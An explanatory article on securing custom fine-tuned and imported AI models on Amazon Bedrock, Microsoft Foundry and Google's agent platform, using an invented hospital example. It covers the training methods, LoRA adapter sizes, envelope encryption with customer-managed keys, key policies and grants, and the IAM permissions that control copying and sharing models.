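# Enterprise security for customised foundation models: encryption, access control and network isolation

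## What is a customised foundation model, and where are its parts kept?

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that its developer trains on vast amounts of data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform training overview* defines it in almost the same way. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, and their models are called "open-weight". *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) describes one such model, Amazon Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters (roughly, weights) and which companies can download and run on their own machines. Other developers keep the weights on guarded servers, and customers only send prompts and get answers back.

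A custom model is a foundation model that a customer has trained further on its own data, or a customer's own model that it has brought onto a cloud platform. Three large platforms support custom models: Amazon Bedrock, from Amazon Web Services (AWS); Microsoft Foundry, on Microsoft's Azure cloud; and Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, known as Vertex AI until 2026. Each platform serves many customers, or tenants, on shared infrastructure, and protects custom models with encryption, permissions and private network connections. Each control covers particular files and traffic, so a customer first has to know what the files are and whose account they are in.

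Microsoft's sales argument for customising is that every company can now buy the same leading models, so a company's advantage must come from its own data and expertise (*From model choice to your durable advantage*, 2026). If so, the data that goes into a custom model will often be the data its owner would least like to lose.

### Ways to change a model

The example from here on is an invented hospital group. When a patient goes home, a hospital doctor writes a discharge letter to the patient's family doctor with the diagnosis, treatment and medicines. The group has years of these letters and wants a model that drafts new ones in its house style.

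Fine-tuning, the usual method, trains the model further on labelled examples, each of which pairs an input with the answer the customer wants. For the hospital, the input is a set of clinical notes and the answer is the letter a doctor wrote from them. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a job on Foundry needs at least 10 examples, 50 good ones are a sensible start, and hundreds or thousands bring success. Each training file must be under 512 megabytes, so the hospital's entire training set could fit on a memory stick.

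Continued pre-training uses unlabelled text instead. The hospital would train the model on the letters alone, without matching notes, so that it learned their vocabulary and style. AWS added the method to Bedrock as a preview in November 2023, and its *Continued pre-training in Amazon Bedrock now available in preview* (2023) recommends it for specialised fields that public training data covers poorly.

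Reinforcement fine-tuning needs fewer examples, but it also needs a grader. The model drafts several answers to each prompt, the grader scores them, and training adjusts the model towards higher-scoring answers. In November 2026, Google Cloud suggested using a few dozen to a few hundred prompts and let customers combine up to 16 scoring functions. The hospital might write a grader that checks whether every medicine in the notes also appears in the letter. On Google's platform, such a grader can run at a web address the customer hosts. On Bedrock, it can run as the customer's own code in Lambda, AWS's service for short programs, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. In both cases, the draft letters are sent to the grader during training and may contain patients' details, so the hospital has to secure the grader too.

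A customer can also train a model elsewhere and import it by uploading the complete weights. In August 2026, AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* listed limits of under 200 gigabytes of weights for a text model and under 100 gigabytes for one that also handles images. The weights must be in the Safetensors file format, which stores only numbers. Files in an older format, Pickle, can contain code that runs when someone opens them.

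### Why an adapter is small

Fine-tuning need not touch the original weights at all. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are rectangular grids of weights. Take one with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Full fine-tuning may change every entry, and there are

4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves this grid W as it is and trains two thin grids: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a grid of the full size, and the model then runs with W + BA in place of W. The thin grids together hold

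(4,096 × 16) + (16 × 4,096) = 131,072 numbers,

or 0.8% of the original. At two bytes per number, the full grid takes up about 34 megabytes and the pair of thin ones about a quarter of a megabyte. The 16 is the rank. It caps the number of independent patterns of change that the extra weights can express, and doubling it doubles their size. These extra weights, collected over all the grids that the method alters, form the adapter.

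Microsoft uses LoRA for fine-tuning on Foundry, but loosely describes it as a lower-rank approximation of the original matrix. In LoRA, only the change to the matrix has low rank. Google's reinforcement tuning of Gemini also trains a LoRA adapter. For open models such as Llama 3.1, Google lets the customer choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning, which can produce higher quality but costs more, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. A custom model may therefore be a small add-on or a complete new set of weights, depending on the platform and the method.

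An adapter is so small that its theft would hardly show in a company's network traffic, but it does nothing without its base model. A thief who takes an adapter for Llama can download Llama and rebuild the whole custom model, which isn't possible with Gemini because its base model isn't published. Losing a Gemini adapter may still do harm, because its weights can hold traces of the letters it was trained on.

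### Which models a customer can adapt

Platforms let customers adapt far fewer models than they sell for ordinary use, and the lists of adaptable models change often. AWS gives Bedrock's lists in *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* and on a separate page about reinforcement fine-tuning. The evidence for Google is thinner. A customer who posted an *Allowlist request* on Google's developer forum by June 2026 could see only Gemini 2.5 models available for tuning and asked to join a restricted trial of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. StreamingMeme's automated summary of Google's documentation, from the same month, adds Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it is a weak source.

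| Platform and method | Models open to customisation | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, fine-tuning | Amazon Nova 2 Lite, Nova Micro, Lite, Pro and Canvas; two Amazon Titan models; Claude 3 Haiku; Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 | AWS, July 2026 |
| Bedrock, reinforcement fine-tuning | Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3 32B | AWS, August 2026 |
| Foundry, all methods | GPT-4o and 4o-mini; GPT-4.1 in three sizes; o4-mini; GPT-5 with restricted access; in preview, Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b | Microsoft, May 2026 |
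| Google, supervised tuning | Gemini 2.5 models; Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with restricted access | *Allowlist request*, June 2026 |

Microsoft's list still showed GPT-5, which appears in the table, as in private preview, but Microsoft announced in May 2026 that reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 had reached general availability for approved customers.

The models that Bedrock lets customers customise lag behind those it offers for ordinary use. The only Anthropic model on the customisation list has a March 2024 date in its identifier, whereas by December 2026, Haranas reports, Bedrock was offering OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber to eligible customers for ordinary use. Importing a model does not close the gap either, because Bedrock accepts only models built to one of a fixed list of designs. *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (2026), an August compatibility survey, found that none of five leading open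 models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, used a listed design.

Customers who want more choice can use related services. In March 2026, AWS added 12 more open-weight models to SageMaker, its more general machine-learning service (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). Foundry can run customers' own weights through a partner, Fireworks AI, an option Microsoft made generally available in June (Microsoft, 2026).

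OpenAI is closing the equivalent service on its own platform, and lists 6 January 2027 as the date when it restricts new self-serve fine-tuning jobs. In a notice to customers, which a user reproduced in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, OpenAI promises that existing tuned models will run until it retires the base model. Microsoft, by contrast, has extended training on gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini for current Foundry customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Companies that want to fine-tune an OpenAI model will increasingly have to trust Microsoft's cloud to do it.

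### The hospital's assets, from training file to log

Suppose the hospital group picks Bedrock. An AWS account is a container for one customer's storage, programs and users. The training files start in the hospital group's own account, in a bucket (a storage folder) in S3, AWS's storage service. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* states that the training job downloads its input from that bucket. The letters therefore exist in a second place while the job runs.

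The second place is a set of accounts that AWS owns and Bedrock's staff run, which AWS calls model deployment accounts. There is one for each model developer in each Region (a geographic cluster of AWS data centres). When a developer such as Meta delivers a model, Bedrock copies the developer's training and serving software into the account. The developer cannot access the account, so, according to AWS's *Data protection*, it cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and answers.

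AWS Community's *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture* (2024), a summary of a conference talk, describes how customisation worked in July 2024. A Bedrock service account directs the work, and the training runs in the deployment account, which reaches the hospital's bucket through a dedicated network interface. The summary describes this access as read-only, but the job must also be able to write to a bucket the customer names, because it uploads its training metrics there.

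Bedrock returns the metrics to the hospital but stores the custom model in a bucket that AWS controls, inside the deployment account. The hospital can still encrypt the model with a customer-managed key and decide who may use it. If the hospital had imported a model instead, it would need to consider two copies, because the import job reads the original weights from the hospital's own bucket.

Once the model is in service, a doctor's request goes to the serving endpoint, Bedrock's public-facing address. Bedrock passes it to machines that load the base weights from one bucket and the fine-tuned weights from another. The prompt contains a current inpatient's notes, and the answer contains a draft letter about that patient. Neither was in the training files, so a hospital that removed every name from its old letters would still be sending live patient data through the endpoint.

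The last asset is the log of who called what and when, which AWS's CloudTrail service records. AWS recommends that customers set up CloudTrail. Text that a customer types into names and tags may end up in AWS's own billing or diagnostic logs, so a training job named after a patient or a rare diagnosis could leak that detail outside the hospital's account.

Google divides the same assets differently. Its unit of ownership is the project, and much of the work happens in tenant projects, which Google owns and runs on a customer's behalf. Palo Alto Networks' *ModeLeak* traced the layout when the platform was still called Vertex AI. Tuning took place in a tenant project dedicated to the customer's project, custom training jobs ran in a second tenant project, and models were served from a third. The finished model appeared in a registry in the customer's own project, but the adapter files of deployed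 models were stored in buckets in the serving tenant project, and Google's console had disabled the export button for a tuned language model. The customer could therefore refer to the model through its registry entry but did not hold the weights. Models that different teams had deployed from one customer project shared that project's serving area, so the boundary separated customers from each other but did not separate a customer's own teams.

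When customers start a training job on Foundry, they have some choice over where its data is kept. As of May 2026, Standard training kept the data in the region of the customer's Foundry resource. Global training cost less but copied data and weights to whichever region did the work, and Developer, the cheapest tier, did not guarantee a location. The open-weight models on Microsoft's list had no Standard option, so a hospital legally required to keep its records in one region could not have used them to tune Llama on Foundry. After a job finishes, Foundry keeps the three most recent checkpoints (snapshots of the model from the end of each pass through the data), which customers can copy to other subscriptions. Foundry removes a deployment after 15 days without use, but the model stays until someone deletes it.

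### Who might see or take them

Outsiders, such as criminals or competitors, may steal a password and use the hospital's storage or endpoint as if they worked there. Insiders already have passwords. A data scientist may need to read the training files to do the job, and an administrator can often grant access to anyone, including themselves. Other tenants are unrelated customers who rent the same services, and a flaw in the isolation between accounts could let one of them into the hospital's account.

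The cloud provider runs the machines that store or process the hospital's letters, model and prompts. The model's developer supplies the base model and may want to see how customers use it. Bedrock's deployment accounts are closed to outside developers such as Anthropic and Meta. This gives less assurance with Amazon's own Nova models, because Amazon is both developer and provider, and any barrier between the two roles is internal. The same is true of Gemini on Google's platform.

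Providers and customers divide the work of keeping these parties out under a principle called shared responsibility. AWS, for example, protects the infrastructure that runs its cloud, while the customer must control its own content and securely configure the services it uses. AWS would therefore be at fault if a rival broke into a deployment account, and the hospital would be at fault if it left a bucket of discharge letters open to the public.

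The custom model does not fit neatly on either side of that line. AWS stores the file, but it lists the model, along with the training data and the application, as something the customer controls. The hospital controls the model only by setting permissions and choosing the key, and it depends on AWS to enforce both.

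## How is a stored model encrypted, and who controls the key?

Bedrock automatically encrypts every custom model it stores, as do Microsoft's and Google's platforms. A thief who copied the hospital's model from AWS's bucket could not use it without the key. The hospital can choose who controls that key. Whoever controls it can shut off access to the model, but can also lose the model permanently.

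### Envelope encryption

The platforms encrypt large files with AES, a standard cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The key is a secret number 256 bits long.

Envelope encryption protects a stored model with two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key encrypts the data key. The encrypted data key is stored with the encrypted weights, while the master key stays in a key service, such as AWS Key Management Service (KMS). KMS keeps master keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant machines that encrypt and decrypt internally, so a master key never leaves them in readable form.

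Call the weights M, the data key d and the master key k. The steps are:

1. The platform asks the key service for a data key. According to AWS's *Generate data keys*, KMS returns two versions: d itself, ready for use, and an encrypted copy, e = Encrypt(k, d).
2. The platform encrypts the weights: C = Encrypt(d, M).
3. It stores C and e side by side and discards d.
4. To load the model later, it sends e to the key service and gets back d = Decrypt(k, e). It can then recover the weights: M = Decrypt(d, C).

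Nobody can recover M from C without going through the key service in step 4, which can refuse or log the request. As AWS's *Amazon KMS cryptography essentials* notes, a customer who changes master keys needs to re-encrypt only the data key. For an imported model near Bedrock's 200-gigabyte limit, that means re-encrypting 32 bytes instead of the whole model.

Companies often replace, or "rotate", their master keys on a schedule, and many security policies require it. On Azure, rotation does not re-encrypt the stored data, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest*. Someone who already had d and a copy of C could therefore still read the weights after the rotation.

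### Who can hold the master key

By default, AWS owns the key that encrypts a stored model. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* states that customers cannot view, manage or audit these keys. The keys are free, and customers do not have to maintain them.

A customer-managed key sits in the same AWS hardware, but the customer writes the rules for its use, can disable it, and can read a log of the requests made with it. AWS recommends a customer-managed key for the customisation job, its output files and the finished model.

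Since 2022, customers have also been able to keep the master key outside AWS, on their own hardware. KMS then sends each request to a proxy, a relay program that the customer runs, which passes it to that hardware. According to AWS's *External key stores*, KMS encrypts the data key with its own key material, and the customer's hardware encrypts the result again, so neither AWS nor the customer can decrypt the data key alone. Each request includes the AWS identity behind it, which lets the customer refuse individual requests. The customer can also refuse all requests by switching off the proxy.

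The customer must then keep that hardware running. When AWS launched the feature, it warned that a key store that went down or took longer than about 250 milliseconds to respond would cause failures in every service that relied on it. AWS expects the extra risk to outweigh the perceived security benefit for most customers. It charges the same for both kinds of key, so it has little obvious reason to exaggerate the risk.

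Google has a similar option, Cloud External Key Manager. According to Google Cloud's *CMEK* (customer-managed encryption keys), if the external key is unavailable, Google's platform rejects requests for whatever the key protects, and access can take up to 10 minutes to return once the key is back. In June 2026, Microsoft described keys for Foundry as stored in Key Vault or Managed HSM, both Azure services.

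### What Bedrock does with a customer's key

Suppose the hospital creates a customer-managed key in KMS, and a data scientist specifies that key when she submits the fine-tuning job. She works under a role, which is an identity with a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a limited time.

Bedrock now needs permission to use the hospital's key, so it requests a grant from KMS. A grant is a revocable permission that lets a service use a key for named operations. AWS calls this first grant the primary grant. It is tied to one custom model and lasts until someone deletes the model, when Bedrock ends it automatically.

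The primary grant covers four operations. Bedrock uses DescribeKey to check that the key exists and is of the right type, and GenerateDataKey and Decrypt to carry out steps 1 and 4 above. CreateGrant lets it issue what AWS calls secondary grants for specific tasks, such as running the training job, copying the model or setting up reserved serving capacity. Each secondary grant ends as soon as its task is finished.

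Secondary grants limit the damage if one of these background jobs goes wrong. They allow at most DescribeKey, GenerateDataKey and Decrypt, so a training job cannot use its grant to give anything else access to the key.

CloudTrail records the requests that Bedrock sends to KMS. AWS's sample entry for a new primary grant lists the time, the key, the role of the person who started the job, Bedrock as the calling service, and the four permitted operations. An auditor at the hospital could use such entries to find out which employee connected a model to the key, and when.

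The procedure for imported models is almost the same. In September 2026, AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models* described the customer's key as a second layer of encryption on top of AWS's own. It also listed on-demand inference (pay-per-use requests to the model) among the tasks for which Bedrock creates secondary grants.

### The key policy as a second gate

The hospital's doctors can use the model only if both Bedrock and the role that sends their requests have permission on the key. Bedrock gets its permission through the grant. The hospital gives the role permission in the key policy, a document attached to the key that lists who may do what with it.

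The operations have the same names as before, but two have an extra purpose here. When the data scientist creates the model, Bedrock uses her GenerateDataKey permission to produce a small piece of encrypted text, which it stores beside the model. When somebody later tries to use the model, Bedrock checks whether that person's role can decrypt the text.

| Permission on the key | Purpose on Bedrock | Data scientist's role | Letter-writing program's role |
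|---|---|---|---|
| CreateGrant | Gives Bedrock its primary grant | Yes | No |
| DescribeKey | Lets Bedrock check the key | Yes | No |
| GenerateDataKey | Produces the test text | Yes | No |
| Decrypt | Passes the test | Yes | Yes |

A caller without Decrypt permission cannot use the model, even if the hospital's general permission rules allow that caller to send requests to it. If an administrator accidentally gives all staff access to every model on Bedrock, anyone the key policy leaves out still cannot use the discharge-letter model. The protection is strongest when different people manage the key and the models, because an administrator who controlled both could grant both permissions alone.

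The CreateGrant permission needs the most care. AWS warns that someone given it by a policy can issue grants to any identity, including one in another company's account, even for operations the issuer is not allowed to perform. A dishonest data scientist with this permission could let an outside account decrypt with the hospital's key. The outsider would still need the encrypted files, but if the same key protects the bucket of training letters, the grant would remove one of the letters' two defences.

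AWS's sample policies narrow this opening with the ViaService condition, which makes a permission valid only when a request reaches KMS through a named service, in this case Bedrock in a particular Region. The data scientist can then have Bedrock create a grant by submitting a job, but she cannot create one directly from her laptop. Someone who steals the letter-writing program's credentials can still send prompts to the model but cannot send encrypted data keys to KMS for decryption.

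AWS notes that the ViaService condition applies only when a service acts on behalf of an identity in the customer's account, and that this identity needs permission to use both the key and the service. ViaService therefore limits the hospital's own staff and programs, but not what Bedrock does under its grant.

### How Azure and Google attach a key

On Bedrock, the customer can specify a different key for each model, while on Foundry the customer attaches a key to a Foundry resource, the container for a team's projects and files. Foundry reaches the key through a managed identity, an account under which an Azure resource acts for the customer. The hospital must allow this identity to "wrap" and "unwrap" data keys, Microsoft's terms for encrypting and decrypting them. The master key is an RSA key of at least 2,048 bits. RSA, a cipher with separate keys for encrypting and decrypting, is too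 slow for whole models but suitable for a small data key.

A Foundry customer should choose between Microsoft's encryption key and their own before creating the resource. In April 2026, Microsoft told customers that they could not switch between the two after deployment. By June, it was allowing customers to switch to their own key but not back, and it offered customer keys only in some regions because a related search service was short of capacity.

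On Google's platform, the customer names a key when creating a dataset, model, endpoint or training job. Google uses the key through a service agent, an account it manages for the customer's project. The customer gives this agent a role that allows it to encrypt and decrypt with the key. Google recommends keeping the key and the models in separate projects so that different people can control each.

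Microsoft's and Google's setup instructions tell customers to grant key permissions to the platform's own identity, not to the people who call the model. Google Cloud says that using resources will be much the same as under default encryption. Bedrock's second check on callers, through the key policy, therefore seems to be specific to Bedrock, and a company that moves from AWS to another cloud cannot assume that its key policy will keep unauthorised colleagues out of a model.

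### What the customer's key does not cover

On Bedrock, the key specified for a customisation job protects the model but not the training letters or metrics files. Those are in the hospital's own buckets and follow each bucket's encryption settings, which by default use a key that AWS manages. A hospital that wants its own key on everything has to set it for both the job and the buckets.

Azure has a similar problem. The key on a Foundry resource does not carry over to connected services such as Azure Storage, so the customer must set encryption on each one. When Foundry fine-tunes a model on serverless compute (machines that Microsoft supplies for the length of a job), each machine has an operating-system disk and a temporary disk, where customers can put training data. In April 2026, Microsoft supported only its own keys for both disks, so customers could not use their own. The disks are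 short-lived, but during the job the hospital's letters may be on a disk that the hospital's key does not control.

Google does extend the customer's key to the disks of its custom training machines. Its exclusions lie elsewhere:

- Job names, regions and dataset names stay under Google's default encryption.
- The key on a model does not cover stored conversations. Google's Live API can keep data for resuming a session for up to 24 hours, and its Interactions API can keep conversations for up to seven days. Customers can put this data under their own key with a separate setting, which in October 2026 worked only in Google's US and EU multi-regions.
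- For generative models, Google in October 2026 listed customer-key support in the tuning process for only BERT and T5, two language models from before the chatbot era, and for image generation on graphics processors. It excluded all tuning on TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

Gemini is missing from that list, but a Google Cloud table of security controls has rows for tuning Gemini 3.5 Flash and three Gemini 2.5 models, and a column for customer keys. A hospital that plans to tune Gemini under its own key should ask Google to confirm the customer-key entry for its exact model before uploading any letters.

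Customer-managed keys can cover even less at specialist providers. Fireworks AI, which also runs customers' models inside Foundry, lets customers use their own keys to encrypt datasets and intermediate checkpoints from LoRA training. In August 2026, Fireworks AI's *Customer-Managed Encryption Keys (CMEK)* described this encryption for the final weights as "coming soon". A customer could therefore have its own key on all the intermediate checkpoints but not on the final model it used.

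### What happens when the customer disables the key

On AWS, the hospital can cut off access at several levels. It can remove the Decrypt permission from one role, which locks out the program that uses that role. It can revoke a model's primary grant, which cuts Bedrock off from that model but not from others under the same key. It can also disable the key, which blocks access to everything the key protects. Changes to grants normally take effect within seconds but can take several minutes.

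If the model is in storage, Bedrock can no longer decrypt the data key, so it cannot read or load the weights until the hospital restores access. The effect on a model already in service is harder to predict, because its weights are in the memory of the serving machines, which do not immediately need the key.

AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* uses a virtual disk to explain the general problem. When a customer attaches an encrypted disk to a machine, AWS decrypts the disk's data key once and keeps it in the hardware. If the customer then disables the master key, the machine can still read and write to the disk, but if someone detaches the disk, they can't attach it again.

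The platforms differ in how they handle the equivalent case for models:

| Service | Effect of disabling or revoking the key | Effect on what is already running | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock | Bedrock loses access to the stored model | Not stated | AWS, September 2026 |
| Azure OpenAI | Blocks new fine-tuning, new deployments and downloads of training data | Deployed models keep serving until the customer deletes the deployment | Microsoft, around 2024 |
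| Google | Google can no longer decrypt the stored model | Google takes the model out of service automatically | Google Cloud, October 2026 |
| Fireworks AI | New training jobs fail at once | Running training jobs fail after about five minutes | Fireworks AI, August 2026 |

Under Azure's rule, if the hospital discovered that a fine-tuned model was revealing patients' details and revoked the key, the model would keep answering until the hospital also deleted the deployment. The rule comes from older guidance. In its newer Foundry instructions, Microsoft says only that encrypted data becomes inaccessible until the customer restores the key, and doesn't mention deployed models. Until Microsoft clarifies this, it is safer for customers to assume that the old behaviour continues.

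If Bedrock runs the test-text check on every request, disabling the key would stop every caller, even while the weights were still in memory. AWS does not state how often Bedrock runs the check. The hospital could find out by disabling the key of a trial model and timing how long the model keeps answering.

Anyone who copies a Bedrock model can choose a new key for the copy. If they don't, Bedrock uses a key owned by AWS. Disabling the original key would not stop such a copy from working.

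### Losing the model with the key

Deleting a key is permanent, unlike disabling it. AWS imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days (30 by default), during which customers can cancel the deletion. After that, all data encrypted under the key is permanently unreadable. Even a customer who supplied the key material and kept a copy cannot rebuild a deleted key of the kind Bedrock uses, because KMS ties each piece of encrypted data to the identity of the key that encrypted it. With an external key store, losing the external key has the same result, and AWS has no copy. Before customers can use their own key, Azure requires them to turn on soft delete, which keeps deleted keys recoverable for a time, and purge protection, which stops anyone from erasing them early.

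The hospital could rebuild a lost model by training it again if it still had the letters and the platform still offered the base model. If one key protected both the model and the bucket of letters, deleting that key would destroy the model and the letters needed to retrain it. Using separate keys avoids this, and AWS charged only $1 per key per month in 2022.

Most accidents of this kind probably start when an administrator who is tidying up finds a key that nobody seems to use. AWS now shows when each key was last used, but in most Regions its records start on 23 April 2026. In the post that introduced the feature, AWS warned that a disk in constant use can run for months or years without a request to its key. Similarly, if the hospital kept last year's model in case the new one failed, the old model's key could show no activity until someone needed that model.

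AWS suggests a key-policy rule that prevents anyone from deleting a key used in the past 365 days, but its sample rule also prevents anyone from disabling the key. During an incident, a hospital that had copied the sample unchanged would have to edit the policy before it could disable the key to a model in daily use. It would do better to apply the rule to deletion only.

### Does the key keep the provider out?

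Google Cloud lists "full control of your data" among the benefits of customer keys, which is largely fair for a stored model but not for one in use. The serving machines can calculate only with decrypted weights, so the customer must let the platform decrypt them to use the service. The weights are then readable on machines that the provider runs.

Google says a customer's key does not cover data in memory. Fireworks AI says its machines process training data in plaintext during a job, which it describes as inherent to training. Whether the provider's staff could reach data in memory depends on the rules for staff access and on whether the hardware encrypts memory, not on the customer's key.

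Bedrock's second check uses the test text to establish whether a caller has permission on the key. Bedrock enforces this check against colleagues and intruders who lack that permission, but doesn't need to pass it itself, because it decrypts the weights under its own grant.

Moving the key outside AWS gives the hospital some extra control over a key inside KMS, because its own hardware would receive each request and could refuse it. But if it refused, the model could not load, and once it approved the request, Bedrock would have the data key, as with any other kind of master key. The log records when Bedrock requested a data key, but not what Bedrock or anyone at AWS then did with the decrypted weights.

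AWS's default key already protects the model from a thief who steals a disk or copies a bucket. A customer-managed key also lets the hospital cut off access, provides a log of requests and, on Bedrock, adds a second check on callers. Being able to cut off access is especially useful when the hospital leaves AWS. Under the default key, the hospital has to trust AWS to find and erase every stored copy of the model, including backups. If the hospital deletes its own key, every copy encrypted under that key becomes unreadable, wherever it is. Any copy that a colleague made under a different key would still be readable, so the hospital needs to find such copies before it deletes the key.

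## Who is allowed to train, copy, share and use the model?

A colleague can copy the hospital's model and encrypt the copy with another key only if the hospital has given them permission. On AWS, customers set these permissions in Identity and Access Management (IAM), the system that checks requests to AWS services. The hospital has to decide who may train a model, deploy it, send it prompts or move it elsewhere.

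### How AWS decides on a request

A permission policy is a short document that specifies which principal can perform which actions, on what resources and under what conditions (AWS, *How Amazon Bedrock works with IAM*). The principal is the person or program making the request. When the letter-writing program sends a patient's notes to the model, the principal is the program's role, the action is `bedrock:InvokeModel`, and the resource is the model in service. A condition might require the request to go through a particular guardrail, Bedrock's filter for harmful or private content.

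AWS refuses every request that no policy allows. The one exception is the root user, the original login of an account, which has full access. For everyone else, according to AWS (2025), the check runs roughly as follows:

1. AWS looks through all the policies that apply for a statement that denies the request. A single one is enough to refuse it, whatever the other policies allow.
2. AWS checks the rules for the customer's organisation, which is a group of AWS accounts under common management. Service control policies limit what the people and programs in those accounts can do. Resource control policies limit what anyone can do to the accounts' resources.
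3. AWS checks any policy on the resource itself, such as a storage bucket.
4. AWS checks the policies on the role.
5. AWS checks any upper limit that the customer has set on the role or on the current session.

An organisation-wide rule cannot grant access by itself. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes a user's resulting permissions as the intersection of the user's own policies and the organisation's rules, so both must allow the action.

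Step 3 can surprise an administrator. Within one account, permission in either the resource's policy or the role's policy is enough for most resources. A bucket policy could therefore let a data scientist read the discharge letters even if her role's policies never mention the bucket. For an encryption key, however, the key policy must explicitly allow access.

### Managing a service and using it

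An administrator who sets up a model doesn't need to read what doctors send to it, and a doctor doesn't need to change its encryption key. Azure separates these kinds of work into a management plane and a data plane, each with its own web address. *Authorization in Azure OpenAI Service*, a Journey of the Geek blog post from about 2023 by someone who had helped Microsoft's financial customers set up the service, lists switching to a customer-managed key as a management operation, and uploading training data and sending a prompt as data operations.

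Every Azure OpenAI resource came with two API keys, passwords that a program sends with its requests, and these weakened this separation. The keys gave access to the whole data plane, nobody could restrict that access, and it was very difficult to find out who had used them. Anyone with the management permission `listkeys` could read the keys, and Microsoft's built-in "Cognitive Services User" role included that permission. An employee with this role already had full use of the data plane under their own name, but the keys let them use it anonymously and keep using it after the hospital removed the role, until someone replaced the keys.

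Two other ready-made roles left out `listkeys`. "Cognitive Services OpenAI Contributor" allowed fine-tuning, but when the Journey of the Geek blogger tried to deploy a model with it, Azure refused. "Cognitive Services OpenAI User" was mainly for sending prompts. The blogger recommended it for applications and thought uploaded training data was safe from anyone using the role. But Microsoft's description of the role included the ability to view files, so a hospital should test whether it exposes training data before relying on it.

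At that time, Azure also had no general equivalent of AWS's explicit deny. A role definition could exclude operations by listing them under `notActions`, but a person could still perform them if a second role granted them.

AWS has separate interfaces for managing models and for sending prompts, but the permissions for both begin with `bedrock:`. An administrator who grants `bedrock:*` therefore gives permission to do both.

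### A policy for the hospital

The hospital can divide the work among three roles and add one rule for all its accounts. The table uses Bedrock's permission names as AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock* listed them in July 2026. The rule in the last row is a sample from AWS.

| Applies to | Effect | Action | Resource | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training role | Allow | `bedrock:CreateModelCustomizationJob` | The chosen base model and the hospital's custom models | None |
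| Training role | Allow | `iam:PassRole` | The service role for training jobs | Only when passing it to Bedrock |
| Deployment role | Allow | `bedrock:CreateCustomModelDeployment` | The discharge-letter model | None |
| Letter-writing program's role | Allow | `bedrock:InvokeModel` | One named deployment | None |
| Whole organisation | Deny | `ram:CreateResourceShare`, `ram:UpdateResourceShare` | Everything | The share would allow accounts outside the organisation |

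Administrators write these policies in a format called JSON. The policy for the letter-writing program would look like this, with an invented account number and deployment:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "bedrock:InvokeModel",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock:us-east-1:111122223333:custom-model-deployment/a1b2c3d4e5f6"
  }]
}
```

The date is the version of the policy language. The long string after "Resource" identifies the deployment by service, Region, account and ID. The principal is missing because the hospital attaches the policy to the program's role. With this policy alone, the program can only send prompts to one deployment. To let doctors see the letter appear word by word, the hospital would have to add `bedrock:InvokeModelWithResponseStream`.

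The policy names the deployment, not the model behind it, so the hospital can switch models without changing the program's permissions. Anyone with `bedrock:UpdateCustomModelDeployment` can choose which model writes the letters, so that permission belongs with the deployment role. Imported models are a separate resource type, so a policy for one would name the model directly.

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. Here, a data scientist who slipped false letters into the training set would still need a colleague to put the resulting model into service, which helps only if the colleague tests the model. An administrator who can edit roles can give herself all three, though the organisation-wide denial would still apply to her if she could not change it. In a small hospital one person may have to fill all three roles, but keeping the roles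 separate still limits what a thief can do with the credentials for any one of them.

### Actions that amount to taking a model

The three roles leave out several permissions that would let their holder take the model away or give it to someone else.

**Copying.** By default, a custom model is available only in the account and Region where the customer created it, according to AWS's *Share a model for another account to use*. A user with the `bedrock:CreateModelCopyJob` permission can copy a model to another Region or account. A sample policy in AWS's *Fulfill prerequisites to copy models* uses a condition to restrict the Regions. A hospital that doesn't need copies can deny the action throughout its organisation.

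To share a model with another account, a role needs `ram:CreateResourceShare` and `bedrock:PutResourcePolicy`. If the hospital's own key encrypts the model, the receiving account also needs permission to decrypt with it. The receiving account then makes its own copy, so withdrawing the share later probably doesn't remove that copy.

AWS's *Fulfill prerequisites to share models* requires both accounts to belong to the same organisation. For custom models, the denial in the hospital's policy therefore mostly repeats AWS's own limit, although it also covers the hospital's other resources. An administrator who can invite accounts into the organisation could get around both restrictions by inviting an outside account, because sharing with that account would count as internal once it had joined. The hospital should restrict the power to invite accounts as tightly as the power to share.

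The role that shares the model can get its Bedrock permissions from the broad AmazonBedrockFullAccess policy or from a set of five permissions that AWS provides as an alternative. Customers should use the smaller set, because a role that only shares models doesn't need permission to train or delete them.

AWS's July 2026 list of Bedrock actions includes none for downloading a custom model's weights. An intruder with every Bedrock permission could therefore use the model or copy it to another AWS account, but not download it. Foundry customers can copy checkpoints to other subscriptions, so the hospital would have to control that permission too.

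If the hospital imported its model, the original weights are in its own S3 bucket. Anyone with `s3:GetObject` on that bucket can download them without any Bedrock permission. This makes the bucket the easiest place to steal an imported model, especially if the hospital forgets about it after the import. AWS's *Cross-account access to Amazon S3 bucket for custom model import jobs* explains how to give another account access to a bucket for an import, and that access remains until someone removes it. AWS also shows how to write an organisation-wide resource control policy, which can override that access by denying all S3 requests that don't meet the customer's conditions.

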